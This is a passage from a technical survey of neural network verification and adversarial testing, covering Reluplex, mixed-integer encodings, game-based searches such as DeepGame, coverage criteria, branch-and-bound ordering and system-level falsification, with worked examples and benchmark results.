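The experiments ran on a laptop. On MNIST, the tool changed the label of most images by altering fewer than 100 values in the first hidden layer, and for some images fewer than 30 were enough. Finding a counterexample took up to several minutes on MNIST and between a few seconds and 20 minutes on CIFAR-10.

Huang and colleagues also tested a network for German traffic signs. After about 20 minutes, DLV found a change that made the network classify a stop sign as a 30 speed limit, with a confidence of 0.79. DLV took only seconds to make it classify an 80 speed limit as a 30 speed limit, with a confidence of 0.99. On ImageNet, changes to 6,346 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, caused a street sign to be classified as a bird house.

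A second street sign kept its label when the tool could change 20,000 neurons, and the tool reported it safe. Those neurons are only 0.6% of that layer, so the result doesn't cover changes to the rest, and such reports of safety are much weaker evidence than the counterexamples.

DLV was competitive at finding counterexamples, but not the best. On 500 MNIST images it succeeded 98% of the time, with an average L2 distance of 0.27 by the paper's measure. JSMA, an attack that uses gradients to choose which pixels to change, succeeded 99% of the time with an average distance of 0.11. Trying many different orders of changes can help DLV find closer counterexamples. On one image, this search found a counterexample at a distance of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for JSMA.

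Katz and colleagues objected that DLV's guarantee holds only if a finite set of points correctly represents an infinite region. Huang and colleagues replied in an extended version of their paper that Katz's method, Reluplex, had been shown only on networks with 300 ReLUs, whereas their own MNIST network had 630,016. Both points are correct. DLV could run on large networks because it searched only a small part of each region. Reluplex searched the whole region, which was possible because its networks were small.

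### Reluplex: splitting a ReLU only when necessary

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a starting value, finds one that breaks its limits, and corrects it by adjusting others. It repeats this until all the limits hold, or until no adjustment can help, which means there is no solution. Simplex can handle the weighted sums in a neural network because they are linear, but it can't handle a ReLU.

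One solution is to consider the active and inactive case of every ReLU separately, because each combination of cases is a linear problem. The small network with a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and margin m = 1.5 − (a + b) has four combinations for x between −1 and 1:

| a | b | Possible x | Margin | Least margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | only 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | 1.5 − x | 0.5 |
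| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | 1.5 + x | 0.5 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The smallest margin is 0.5, so there is no counterexample. The gradient attack in the first section stopped at x = 1 without determining whether one existed. But the number of combinations doubles with each ReLU, so 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

Reluplex avoids most of these splits. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, which may at first break the ReLU rule. It solves the linear constraints, looks for pairs that break the rule and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing the same pair five times, a limit that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment.

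Suppose the constant in the small network is 0.8 instead of 1.5, and the question is whether the margin can be −0.1 or lower. This requires a + b to be at least 0.9. Starting with every variable at 0, the method could raise a to 0.9. That makes a wrong, because x is still 0 and ReLU(0) is 0. Changing x to 0.9 corrects a, and b correctly remains 0. The method has found the counterexample x = 0.9 without splitting anything.

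When the threshold is 1.5, the method checks whether a + b can reach it. Each repair now violates another constraint. If a is 1.5, then x must also be 1.5, which is outside its range. If x is 1, then a is 1 and b would have to be 0.5, but ReLU(−1) is 0. The method eventually splits on a. In the active case, x is at least 0, so b is 0 and a + b is at most 1. In the inactive case, a is 0 and b is at most 1. Neither case reaches 1.5, so no counterexample exists. Because the split on a also settled b, the method needed two cases instead of four.

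Reluplex keeps tightening the limits on each variable, and a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. When the method reaches a contradiction, it also identifies the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, the method can undo the last three at once.

Reluplex is sound and complete in principle, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic, and rounding errors weaken the guarantee. Researchers continue to build on it, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, the most common type in image classification.

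### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy because it takes only one run of the network. To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues convert a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network.

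A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", each with three parts. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The conversion represents true by 1 and false by 0, and "not q" by 1 − q. For a clause whose parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr)$$

If at least one part is true, the sum is 1 or more, the ReLU gives 0 and y is 1. If all three are false, y is 0. The network then adds up the y values of all the clauses. For a formula with 20 clauses, the verifier must check whether the output can be 20. Any verifier that could always answer this quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

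A network's inputs can be fractions, which complicates the proof. If every variable is 0.5, the parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and every formula appears to have a solution. To keep each variable p close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues require ReLU(ε − p) + ReLU(p − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for some very small ε. As printed, this condition doesn't work, because p = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. The proof is easy to repair by requiring p − ReLU(2p − 1) to be 0 instead. That expression equals the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it is 0 only when p is 0 or 1.

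NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as networks grow, but many individual questions are still easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Because the answers were known in advance, the networks were useful for finding bugs in verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools answered all 100 correctly.

### Aircraft networks in 2017 and 2026

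Katz and colleagues built Reluplex for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had replaced the system's original advice table, which took up more than two gigabytes, with 45 networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs and scores five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

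General-purpose solvers performed poorly on these networks. Katz and colleagues tested four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two of the SMT solvers solved two problems each, the other two solved none, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each.

Ten realistic properties took much longer. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and timed out on four, after about four and a half days of computing in total. It took just over two days to prove that a single network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. Reluplex left one property unsettled, that a particular network never advises a strong turn when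 the aircraft are well separated in height.

The counterexamples required interpretation. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow aircraft, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this was later found to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even if the other aircraft is far away. The requirement had been badly chosen. A counterexample to a different property, found after 11 hours, exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

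Reluplex could also check local robustness. For one input, a proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but this worked only for small networks. It doubles the number of ReLUs and requires searching the whole input space instead of a small region.

These questions are now easy. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties and checked the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Even SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool described in the first section, settled 92. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since the three leading tools ran on machines with graphics processors. Their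 developers also had years to study these networks.

ACAS Xu is a poor guide to verifying image classifiers, mainly because its networks have only five inputs. A verifier can halve the range of each input and examine the resulting 32 regions one by one. Doing the same for the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image would produce 2^784 regions, far too many to examine.

### Exact search with whole-number variables

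Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake gave the problem to a different kind of solver in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding describes its output y with an extra variable δ, which must be 0 or 1:

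$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le z - l(1 - \delta)$$

If δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z (the active case). If δ is 0, the first and third force y to be 0 (the inactive case). A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no δ.

With the whole network in this form, a solver can find the smallest margin within a given radius. It can also find the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified one, which is the maximum safe radius. The solver usually begins by letting each δ take fractional values, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program whose solution is a lower bound on the true minimum. If the bound is not good enough, the solver picks one δ and solves the problem with it set to 0 and again with it set to 1.

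The limits l and u strongly affect how well this works. In their comparison with Gurobi, Katz and colleagues used one large number, M, in place of both limits. If M is 1,000, z is 0 and δ is 0.5, the constraints allow y to be as high as 500, although the true value is 0. With limits of −1 and 1, they allow at most 0.5. Loose limits make the solver's early bounds almost useless, so it has to split more often. This may partly explain why Gurobi timed out on every ACAS Xu question that required splitting.

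*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits Tjeng and colleagues with making the exact search for nearest counterexamples more efficient than it was with Reluplex. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still applies their encoding to smaller networks after calculating tight limits for each neuron.

### How close attacks come to the nearest counterexample

Exact methods made it possible to test attacks by checking whether any counterexample is closer to the original image than the one the attack returns. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to do this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*.

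Carlini and colleagues began with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the distance to the image plus a penalty for not yet reaching a chosen wrong label. If the attack finds a counterexample at a distance of 0.042, the nearest one lies somewhere between 0 and 0.042. Reluplex then checks for a counterexample within 0.021. If there is one, the upper limit falls to at most 0.021; if not, the lower limit rises to 0.021. Repeating this about six times narrows the range to less than 0.001, which is where they stopped.

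Their tiny network had three layers of 24 hidden neurons and read MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They tried to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits, which made 90 searches. They repeated these on a copy of the network that had undergone adversarial training, in which an attack generates adversarial examples for the network to learn from. They measured the changes to an image in two norms, L-infinity and L1, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The distances below are averages over the searches that finished.

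| Network and norm | Searches finished | Distance found by the attack | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

More than half of the L-infinity searches on the ordinary network timed out, even though it had only 72 hidden neurons, about a quarter as many as an ACAS Xu network. The L1 searches were harder because measuring that distance requires an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

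Under L-infinity, the exact search improved on the attack by an average of 11.6% on both networks. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the distance the attack had found, because the attack had descended in the wrong direction and stopped at a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the true nearest counterexample, the attack found it. Moving it in random directions did not help much, so restarting the attack many times may not correct this kind of error.

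Carlini and colleagues take the results as support for the view of Mądry and colleagues that gradient attacks are close to the best possible. That seems fair for averages on this network. The results are much less reassuring for a single image, because the network may already fail at a radius of 0.03 when the attack first succeeds at 0.05. If the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for other wrong labels of the same image.

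### Whether adversarial training moves the minimum

Several published defences had withstood existing attacks but then failed against new ones, and adversarial training could have had the same weakness. An exact search can rule this out, because no future attack can find a counterexample closer than the proved minimum.

Carlini and colleagues compared the two networks on the 35 pairs of image and wrong label for which both L-infinity searches finished. The average distance to the nearest counterexample rose 4.2-fold, from 0.039 to 0.165. The attack overshot this minimum distance by about the same proportion on both networks, so there was no sign that the training had merely made the attack less effective.

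In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the adversarially trained network had a closer counterexample than the ordinary one, by 12.8% on average. The 35 cases may be unrepresentative, since they exclude every search that timed out. Over all 90 pairs, the smallest distances found averaged 0.061 on the ordinary network and 0.203 on the adversarially trained one, about 3.3 times as large. An unfinished search gives only an upper limit on the distance to the closest counterexample, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.

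Adversarial training also made the network much easier to verify. Reluplex finished 81 of the 90 L-infinity searches, up from 38 without it, although the distances to search were larger. Carlini and colleagues tested whether the adversarially trained network made less use of its ReLUs by counting how many switched between active and inactive from each image to its counterexample. They found no significant difference between the two networks and had no other explanation.

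## Guided searches that can stop at any time, 2017 to 2026

Reluplex often ran out of time even on a tiny image classifier, and classifiers in ordinary use are thousands of times larger. From 2017, researchers built anytime searches, which keep a current best answer, improve it as they run, and return it whenever the user stops them. For an image, the answer can be the distance to the closest counterexample found so far, which is an upper limit on the maximum safe radius. Sometimes the answer also includes a lower limit.

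### Image features and a game for two players

Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used the content of a picture to decide which pixels to change. Their tool, SafeCV, starts with SIFT, an older computer vision method that uses no neural network. SIFT blurs the picture by different amounts and finds spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. Each spot, called a keypoint, has a position, a size and a strength, which is greater if the spot persists at several levels of blur.

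The tool then gives every pixel a probability of being chosen. Each keypoint contributes a bell-shaped curve whose width is set by the keypoint's size and whose weight is set by its strength. If a picture had two keypoints, of strength 3 and 1, the tool would search near the stronger one 75% of the time. Pixels far from any keypoint still have a small chance of being chosen. The search is a black-box method because it needs only the classifier's scores for each altered picture, whereas a gradient attack also needs the network's weights.

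Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a two-player, turn-based game, which let them use an algorithm from game-playing programs. The feature player chooses a keypoint, and the pixel player chooses a pixel near it and sets it to its highest or lowest value. The game ends when the label changes or the picture differs too much from the original. The feature player tries to find a counterexample as close to the original as possible. The pixel player may help, resist or choose at random. In the experiments it helped, so the game was in effect one search with two kinds of choice.

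They needed one because the full game is enormous. They estimate about 1000^20 states, or 10^60, for small pictures such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Monte Carlo tree search explores a small part of such a game and spends most of its effort on promising moves:

1. Start from the original picture and follow the moves that look best so far, until reaching a picture whose next moves the search has not tried.
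2. Add those next moves to the tree.
3. From each one, play random moves until the game ends.
4. Give the result a reward of 1 divided by the final picture's distance from the original, and add it to the total of every move that led there.
5. Repeat until the time runs out, and return the closest counterexample found.

A move that has done well deserves more attention, but a move with one bad result may only have been unlucky. The usual rule for balancing the two picks the move with the highest value of

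$$\frac{r}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}}$$

where r is the move's total reward, n is how often the search has tried it and N is how often the search has visited the picture before it. Suppose the search has tried one pixel ten times with an average reward of 0.2, and another pixel twice with an average of 0.1. The values are about 0.9 and 1.7, so the search tries the second pixel next, despite its lower average.

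### A red light that one pixel turned green

Wicker and colleagues tried SafeCV on a network that had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures, with an accuracy above 90%. Each picture has 112 by 112 pixels in colour, or 37,632 values. The network labels each picture "red", "green" or "no traffic light". On 1,000 pictures, SafeCV changed the label by altering 4.85 values on average, and took 0.303 seconds per picture, including the time to read and write the files.

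The researchers then tried to make the network classify pictures as green. After they excluded those it already classified that way, the tool succeeded on all 500 that remained. On average, it took 0.21 seconds and altered 3.23 values per picture, which is just over one pixel, because every move changes all three colour values of a pixel. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

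The researchers acknowledge that a real car would also rely on other sensors. Setting one pixel to an extreme value is a small change only under L0. Still, the results show that a classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary pictures and yet extremely sensitive to changes in single pixels.

SafeCV did less well on standard datasets. On MNIST, with one minute per picture, it changed an average of 14.1 values, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 8.5 and two versions of JSMA needed 17 and 20. On CIFAR-10 it changed 9 values and Carlini–Wagner 5.8, but the Carlini–Wagner figure is in pixels, each of which has three values, so it is unclear which did better. On large ImageNet pictures, the examples in the paper took between 113 and 287 changes. In one of these, the classification changed from great white shark to tiger shark, which many people could also confuse.

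### When checking a few points proves something

A random search that finds no counterexample cannot rule one out unless something is known about the pictures between those it tried. For example, the margin of the small network from the first section is 1.5 minus the absolute value of x, so it changes no faster than x does. At x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 the margin is 1.0. Every other allowed input is within 0.5 of one of these two, so its margin can be at most 0.5 lower, and the two checks together prove that the margin is at least 0.5 for every allowed input.

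A function's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which it can change, and for this margin it is 1. If the network has 0.8 in place of 1.5, the same two checks give margins of 0.3 and guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.2 everywhere, which doesn't show whether a counterexample exists. In this case there are counterexamples, at x = 1 and x = −1.

Wicker and colleagues use the same idea to state when their search would amount to a proof. Three conditions have to hold:

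- The search has explored the whole game. It has then found the closest counterexample among the pictures on a grid, meaning those that differ from the original by whole steps of size τ.
- The closest counterexample on the grid, if there is one, lies outside the region in question.
- The steps are small enough that no counterexample can hide between grid pictures. The paper requires τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is a Lipschitz constant of the network and ℓ is the smallest change in confidence between any two pictures with different labels.

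No practical search can meet the first condition, because a grid with three values per pixel has 3^784 points for an MNIST picture. The tool instead stops when it has found no closer counterexample for a chosen number of rounds, such as 20. The third condition cannot be met if ℓ covers all possible pictures. Two pictures on either side of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close, and so can their confidences, so ℓ is zero and no step is small enough. The researchers suggest estimating ℓ from training and test pictures, but this cannot support a guarantee about other pictures.

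### DeepGame: limits from above and below

Wu, Wicker and colleagues extended the game to produce both upper and lower limits on the maximum safe radius in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018). Their tool, DeepGame, uses Monte Carlo tree search for the upper limit and A*, an algorithm best known for finding shortest routes, for the lower limit. A* continues from the picture with the smallest estimated total distance, which is the distance so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. The result is a valid lower limit only if the estimate of the remaining distance is never too high.

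DeepGame gets a safe estimate from the margin:

$$\text{distance still to go} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{fastest rate at which the margin can fall}}$$

The small network with 0.8 has a margin of 0.8 at x = 0, and the margin falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, so no counterexample is closer than 0.8. There is a counterexample at x = 0.9, so the maximum safe radius is between 0.8 and 0.9. Here the radius equals the lower limit.

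On real pictures the gap is much wider. For one MNIST picture of a 4, DeepGame gave an upper limit of 2.84 and a lower limit of 0.012 on the L2 distance to the nearest counterexample. The upper limit is more than 200 times the lower one, so the two limits do little to narrow down that distance. Each round of tree search took minutes, and rounds of A* went from minutes to hours as the tree grew. When Wu and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and let the tool change more of the picture, the two limits moved further apart.

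Wu and colleagues also prove that the closest counterexample on the grid is at most half a grid cell's diagonal further away than the true closest one. Instead of using the single gap ℓ, their proof requires each grid picture to have a margin so large that the label cannot change within that half-diagonal. As stated, this applies to every grid picture in the region, including misclassified ones. But the neighbourhoods of the grid pictures together cover the region, so if the label is constant within each of them, it is constant throughout (apart from exact ties). The condition therefore fails in any region that contains a counterexample, which is where the error limit would be useful. The upper limits don't depend on this proof.

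The traffic-sign results come from DeepGame. A change of 0.88 in L2 distance switched the classification of a German sign from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight", and another small change switched the classification of a different sign from "speed limit 80" to "pedestrian crossing".

In a competitive version of the game, the feature player tries to prevent a counterexample by choosing the part of the picture that is hardest to attack. Wu and colleagues divided a picture of a 70 speed limit sign into ten parts. In each of the five most influential parts, changing a single pixel fooled the network, but in at least one other part the tree search found no counterexample. Unless that search was complete, a counterexample could still exist there. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, the tool found counterexamples in all ten parts, at distances of up to 1.75.

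DeepGame can also use A* only to find counterexamples. In this version, it deliberately overestimates the remaining distance and gives up the lower limit. Wu and colleagues compared this version with five other tools on the first 1,000 test pictures of each collection, allowing up to ten minutes per picture. The averages include only pictures that the network had classified correctly and for which the tool found a counterexample.

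| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame found closer counterexamples than DLV, Huang and colleagues' exhaustive tool, in about a thirtieth to a fortieth of the time. DeepGame's advantage over SafeCV may come partly from how it chose pixels. In this test it ranked them by their effect on the classifier's output, whereas SafeCV used SIFT.

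L0-TRE, also known as DeepTRE, was the fastest tool on both collections. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, it estimates the average maximum safe radius over a whole test set under L0. It tightens upper and lower bounds on that average as it runs, and processes many images at once on a GPU.

### DeepGO: a sawtooth under the margin

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, use the Lipschitz constant more directly. Their tool, DeepGO, finds the lowest and highest value that an output can take in a given region. If it has computed the margin w at two neighbouring inputs y₁ and y₂, and the Lipschitz constant is K, then the margin between them cannot fall below

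$$\frac{w(y_1) + w(y_2)}{2} - \frac{K\,(y_2 - y_1)}{2}$$

This is the point where the lines falling from the left and right values meet. After DeepGO has checked several inputs, these lines form a sawtooth below the true curve. DeepGO always checks the input at the tip of the deepest tooth next, which replaces that tooth with two shallower ones. The deepest remaining tooth gives a lower limit on the minimum, and the lowest margin computed so far gives an upper limit.

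On the small network with 1.5, the search starts at the ends, x = −1 and x = 1, where the margin is 0.5. With K = 1, the tooth between them reaches down to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 at x = 0, where the true margin is 1.5. After the search checks that point, the two new teeth reach down only to 0.5. This equals the lowest margin computed, so the search has found the exact minimum in three checks. If the user knew only that K is at most 2, the lower limit after three checks would be 0, and the search would need more checks to close the gap between 0 and 0.5.

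Since a tight constant saves so much time, DeepGO can estimate K from the steepest slope it has seen so far, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this does no harm because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, but their argument applies only to a search that never stops. Suppose the margin were |x| − 0.2 for x between −1 and 1. It is 0.8 at both ends, so the slope between them is zero, the estimate of K is zero, and the lower bound is flat at 0.8. A search that started with only these two points would stop and report a minimum of 0.8, although x = 0 is a counterexample with a margin of −0.2. More starting points make such a mistake less likely, but the result is a proof only if K comes from the network's weights or another reliable source. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same search and estimates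 K in the same way.

To search over several pixels, DeepGO nests one search inside another, so each value it tries for the first pixel requires a complete search over the second, and so on. In a plain version of this scheme, if each search took ten checks, eight pixels would take 10^8 checks. DeepGO divides computation among the nested searches to reduce the total, but the number of pixels remains the main limit. The number of neurons matters much less, because the tool only needs to run the network.

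Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and SHERLOCK on six networks with only two inputs each. DeepGO took about five seconds on average. On a network with 1,000 neurons, it took 1.8 seconds and SHERLOCK took almost eight minutes, while Reluplex timed out. Networks with so few inputs suit DeepGO very well. The other tools' times came from an earlier paper, though that paper used a more powerful computer.

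They trained seven image classifiers with up to 19 layers on MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They let the tool set eight chosen pixels, about 4% of the picture, to any value. For one picture of a 0, the network's confidence in the right answer could fall from 99.95% to 74.36% but no lower, so its answer would always be 0. For one picture of a 9, another network's confidence in the right answer could fall to 1.8%, and it answered 8. None of the seven networks was safe in every test.

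These limits apply to the outputs in one fixed region. A user can bracket the maximum safe radius by repeating the calculation for regions of different sizes. A region without a counterexample raises the lower limit on the radius, and a region with one lowers the upper limit.

### Tests that reach every neuron

Engineers who test ordinary software often measure coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because processing a single picture runs nearly all of the code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above a chosen threshold.

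DeepXplore uses gradients to change a picture, aiming both to make several networks trained for the same task disagree about it and to activate neurons that have been inactive so far. If two networks give different labels, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the new picture, but the method cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. The tool found thousands of wrong answers, including some from networks that steer cars.

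DeepConcolic, by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), uses concolic testing, which alternates between running a program on a concrete input and solving constraints to find an input that makes it behave differently. The tool picks a neuron that no test has activated, finds the existing test that came closest to activating it, and solves for a small change to that test that activates the neuron. It then checks whether the new picture is still close to a known one and whether its label has changed.

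On the small network, the test x = 0.5 activates a but not b, so the coverage is 50%. Activating b requires −x to be positive, so the solver may return x = −0.5, which raises the coverage to 100%. With the constant 0.8, both tests have a margin of 0.3 and neither exposes a fault, although x = 1 is a counterexample. That input activates the same neuron as x = 0.5, so adding it would not increase the coverage. A suite containing only x = 1 would expose the fault with 50% coverage.

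Experiments on real networks support this. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a reward for coverage to standard attacks. Higher coverage led to fewer failures, less natural pictures and a stronger bias towards certain labels. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) replied that it is a mistake to count neurons one at a time. Their criterion measures how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. They found that it better reflects the variety of a set of tests and leads to more varied errors. Their finding is a good reason to use coverage to generate tests, but not to treat a high score as evidence that few failures remain.

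### Putting a verifier's cases in order

By 2025, tree search had returned inside complete verifiers. The leading ones use branch and bound, which splits a question into cases, for example by fixing a ReLU as active or inactive. A fast calculation then scores each case. A positive score proves the case safe, so the verifier discards it, while a negative score means the case may contain a counterexample. The classic method works through the undecided cases in the order they arise.

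Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, start with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. Their tool, ABONN, rates each undecided case by

$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\hat p}{\hat p_{\min}}$$

Here depth is the number of splits that led to the case, K is the number of ReLUs in the network (not a Lipschitz constant), p̂ is the case's score and p̂_min is the scale for the scores. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A very negative score makes a case more suspicious. Greater depth does too, because each split makes the calculation more precise, so a negative score is less likely to be a false alarm. In the paper's example, the first split gives two cases with scores of −2.52 and −2.65. ABONN continues with −2.65 and finds a counterexample with two fewer calculations than the classic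 order.

ABONN chooses cases by Monte Carlo tree search, so it sometimes tries cases that seem less likely to contain a counterexample. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 552 verification problems and report speed-ups of up to 15.2 times on MNIST networks and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10 networks.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, kept the rating and replaced the tree search. One version of their tool, Oliva, always takes the most suspicious case. Another uses simulated annealing, which makes many random choices at first and fewer as the search goes on. They report speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10. Those are the best cases. The number of questions settled within 1,000 seconds gives a better picture:

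| Tool | MNIST (178 questions) | CIFAR-10 (512 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound in the classic order | 161 | 115 |
| α,β-CROWN | 131 | 176 |
| NeuralSAT | 153 | 190 |
| Oliva, most suspicious first | 162 | 377 |
| Oliva, simulated annealing | 152 | 358 |

The comparison with the classic order is the fairest, because Oliva uses the same calculation and the same rule for choosing splits. Changing only the order more than tripled the number of CIFAR-10 questions settled, but made almost no difference on MNIST. The tests put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, because it gets much of its speed from graphics processors and they ran on a computer with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory.

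Zhang and colleagues found that Oliva helps most when a counterexample exists. If there is none, the verifier must rule out every case, so checking them in a better order cannot make the proof much faster. If Oliva runs out of time, it returns only "timeout", which is less informative than the result of an unfinished DeepGame run. Unlike an attack, Oliva is still sound and complete.

### SobolBox: sampling without a proof

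SobolBox, by contrast, ignores the inside of the network. Ladner and colleagues describe the version in the 2026 competition, which spreads its first inputs over the region with a Sobol sequence because this leaves smaller gaps than random sampling. If none is a counterexample, it takes the inputs with the most extreme outputs and improves them using particle swarm optimisation, in which many search points share their best results, and a local search around the best candidates. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an earlier version that relied mainly on local search.

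In 2026, SobolBox found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu counterexamples on an ordinary processor. That is a strong result for a tool that does not use the network's weights, although the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. Its sampling method handles at most 21,201 inputs, too few for ImageNet photographs of the usual size, and the tool was not entered in the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

SobolBox's "safe" verdicts are unsound, because the lowest margin in a sample may be well above the true minimum. In 2026 it reported two unsafe cases as safe in the cGAN benchmark, whose networks generate and evaluate road pictures and have only five inputs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a correct one, so the two mistakes cancelled out 30 correct answers. For networks with yes-or-no inputs, SobolBox has a separate mode that never reports a property as true.

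## From pixel changes to camera movement and whole vehicles, 2017 to 2026

The searches described so far check only the classifier's label. A small change to a picture that turns "cat" into "dog" counts as a counterexample, whatever the label is used for. In a car or an aircraft, the label is one step in a longer chain, and from 2017 several groups argued that engineers should check the whole chain. A pixel counterexample does no harm if the brakes rely on radar when the classifier errs, while an ordinary scene, such as a car in the middle of a dim road, may cause a crash without any altered pixels.

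### A classifier that is always right, then always wrong

Dreossi and colleagues built a search method around this objection. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values with 256 levels each, so no program can try every picture together with every speed and distance. Their method, compositional falsification, searches the driving conditions and the pictures separately:

1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right. Simulate the machine from many starting conditions and record which ones meet the requirement.
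2. Do the same with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. This is the region of uncertainty, where the classifier's mistakes can decide the outcome.
4. Look for pictures from that region that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Put the real classifier back and simulate the whole machine with those pictures. A run that breaks the requirement is a counterexample for the machine. If there is none, revise the region and continue until time runs out.

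Breach, the temporal-logic falsifier, does the work in steps 1, 2 and 5. In symbols, if U⁺ and U⁻ are the conditions that are safe with the perfect and the always-wrong classifier, the region is

$$U_{\text{rou}} = U^{+} \setminus U^{-}$$

A condition that fails even with a perfect classifier points to a fault in the brakes or the controller. If the car is safe even when the classifier is always wrong, there is no need to search the pictures for that condition, as long as no mixture of right and wrong answers is worse than constant error. That assumption seems reasonable for a car that simply brakes more when it detects more, but a controller that behaves badly when detections flicker on and off could violate it.

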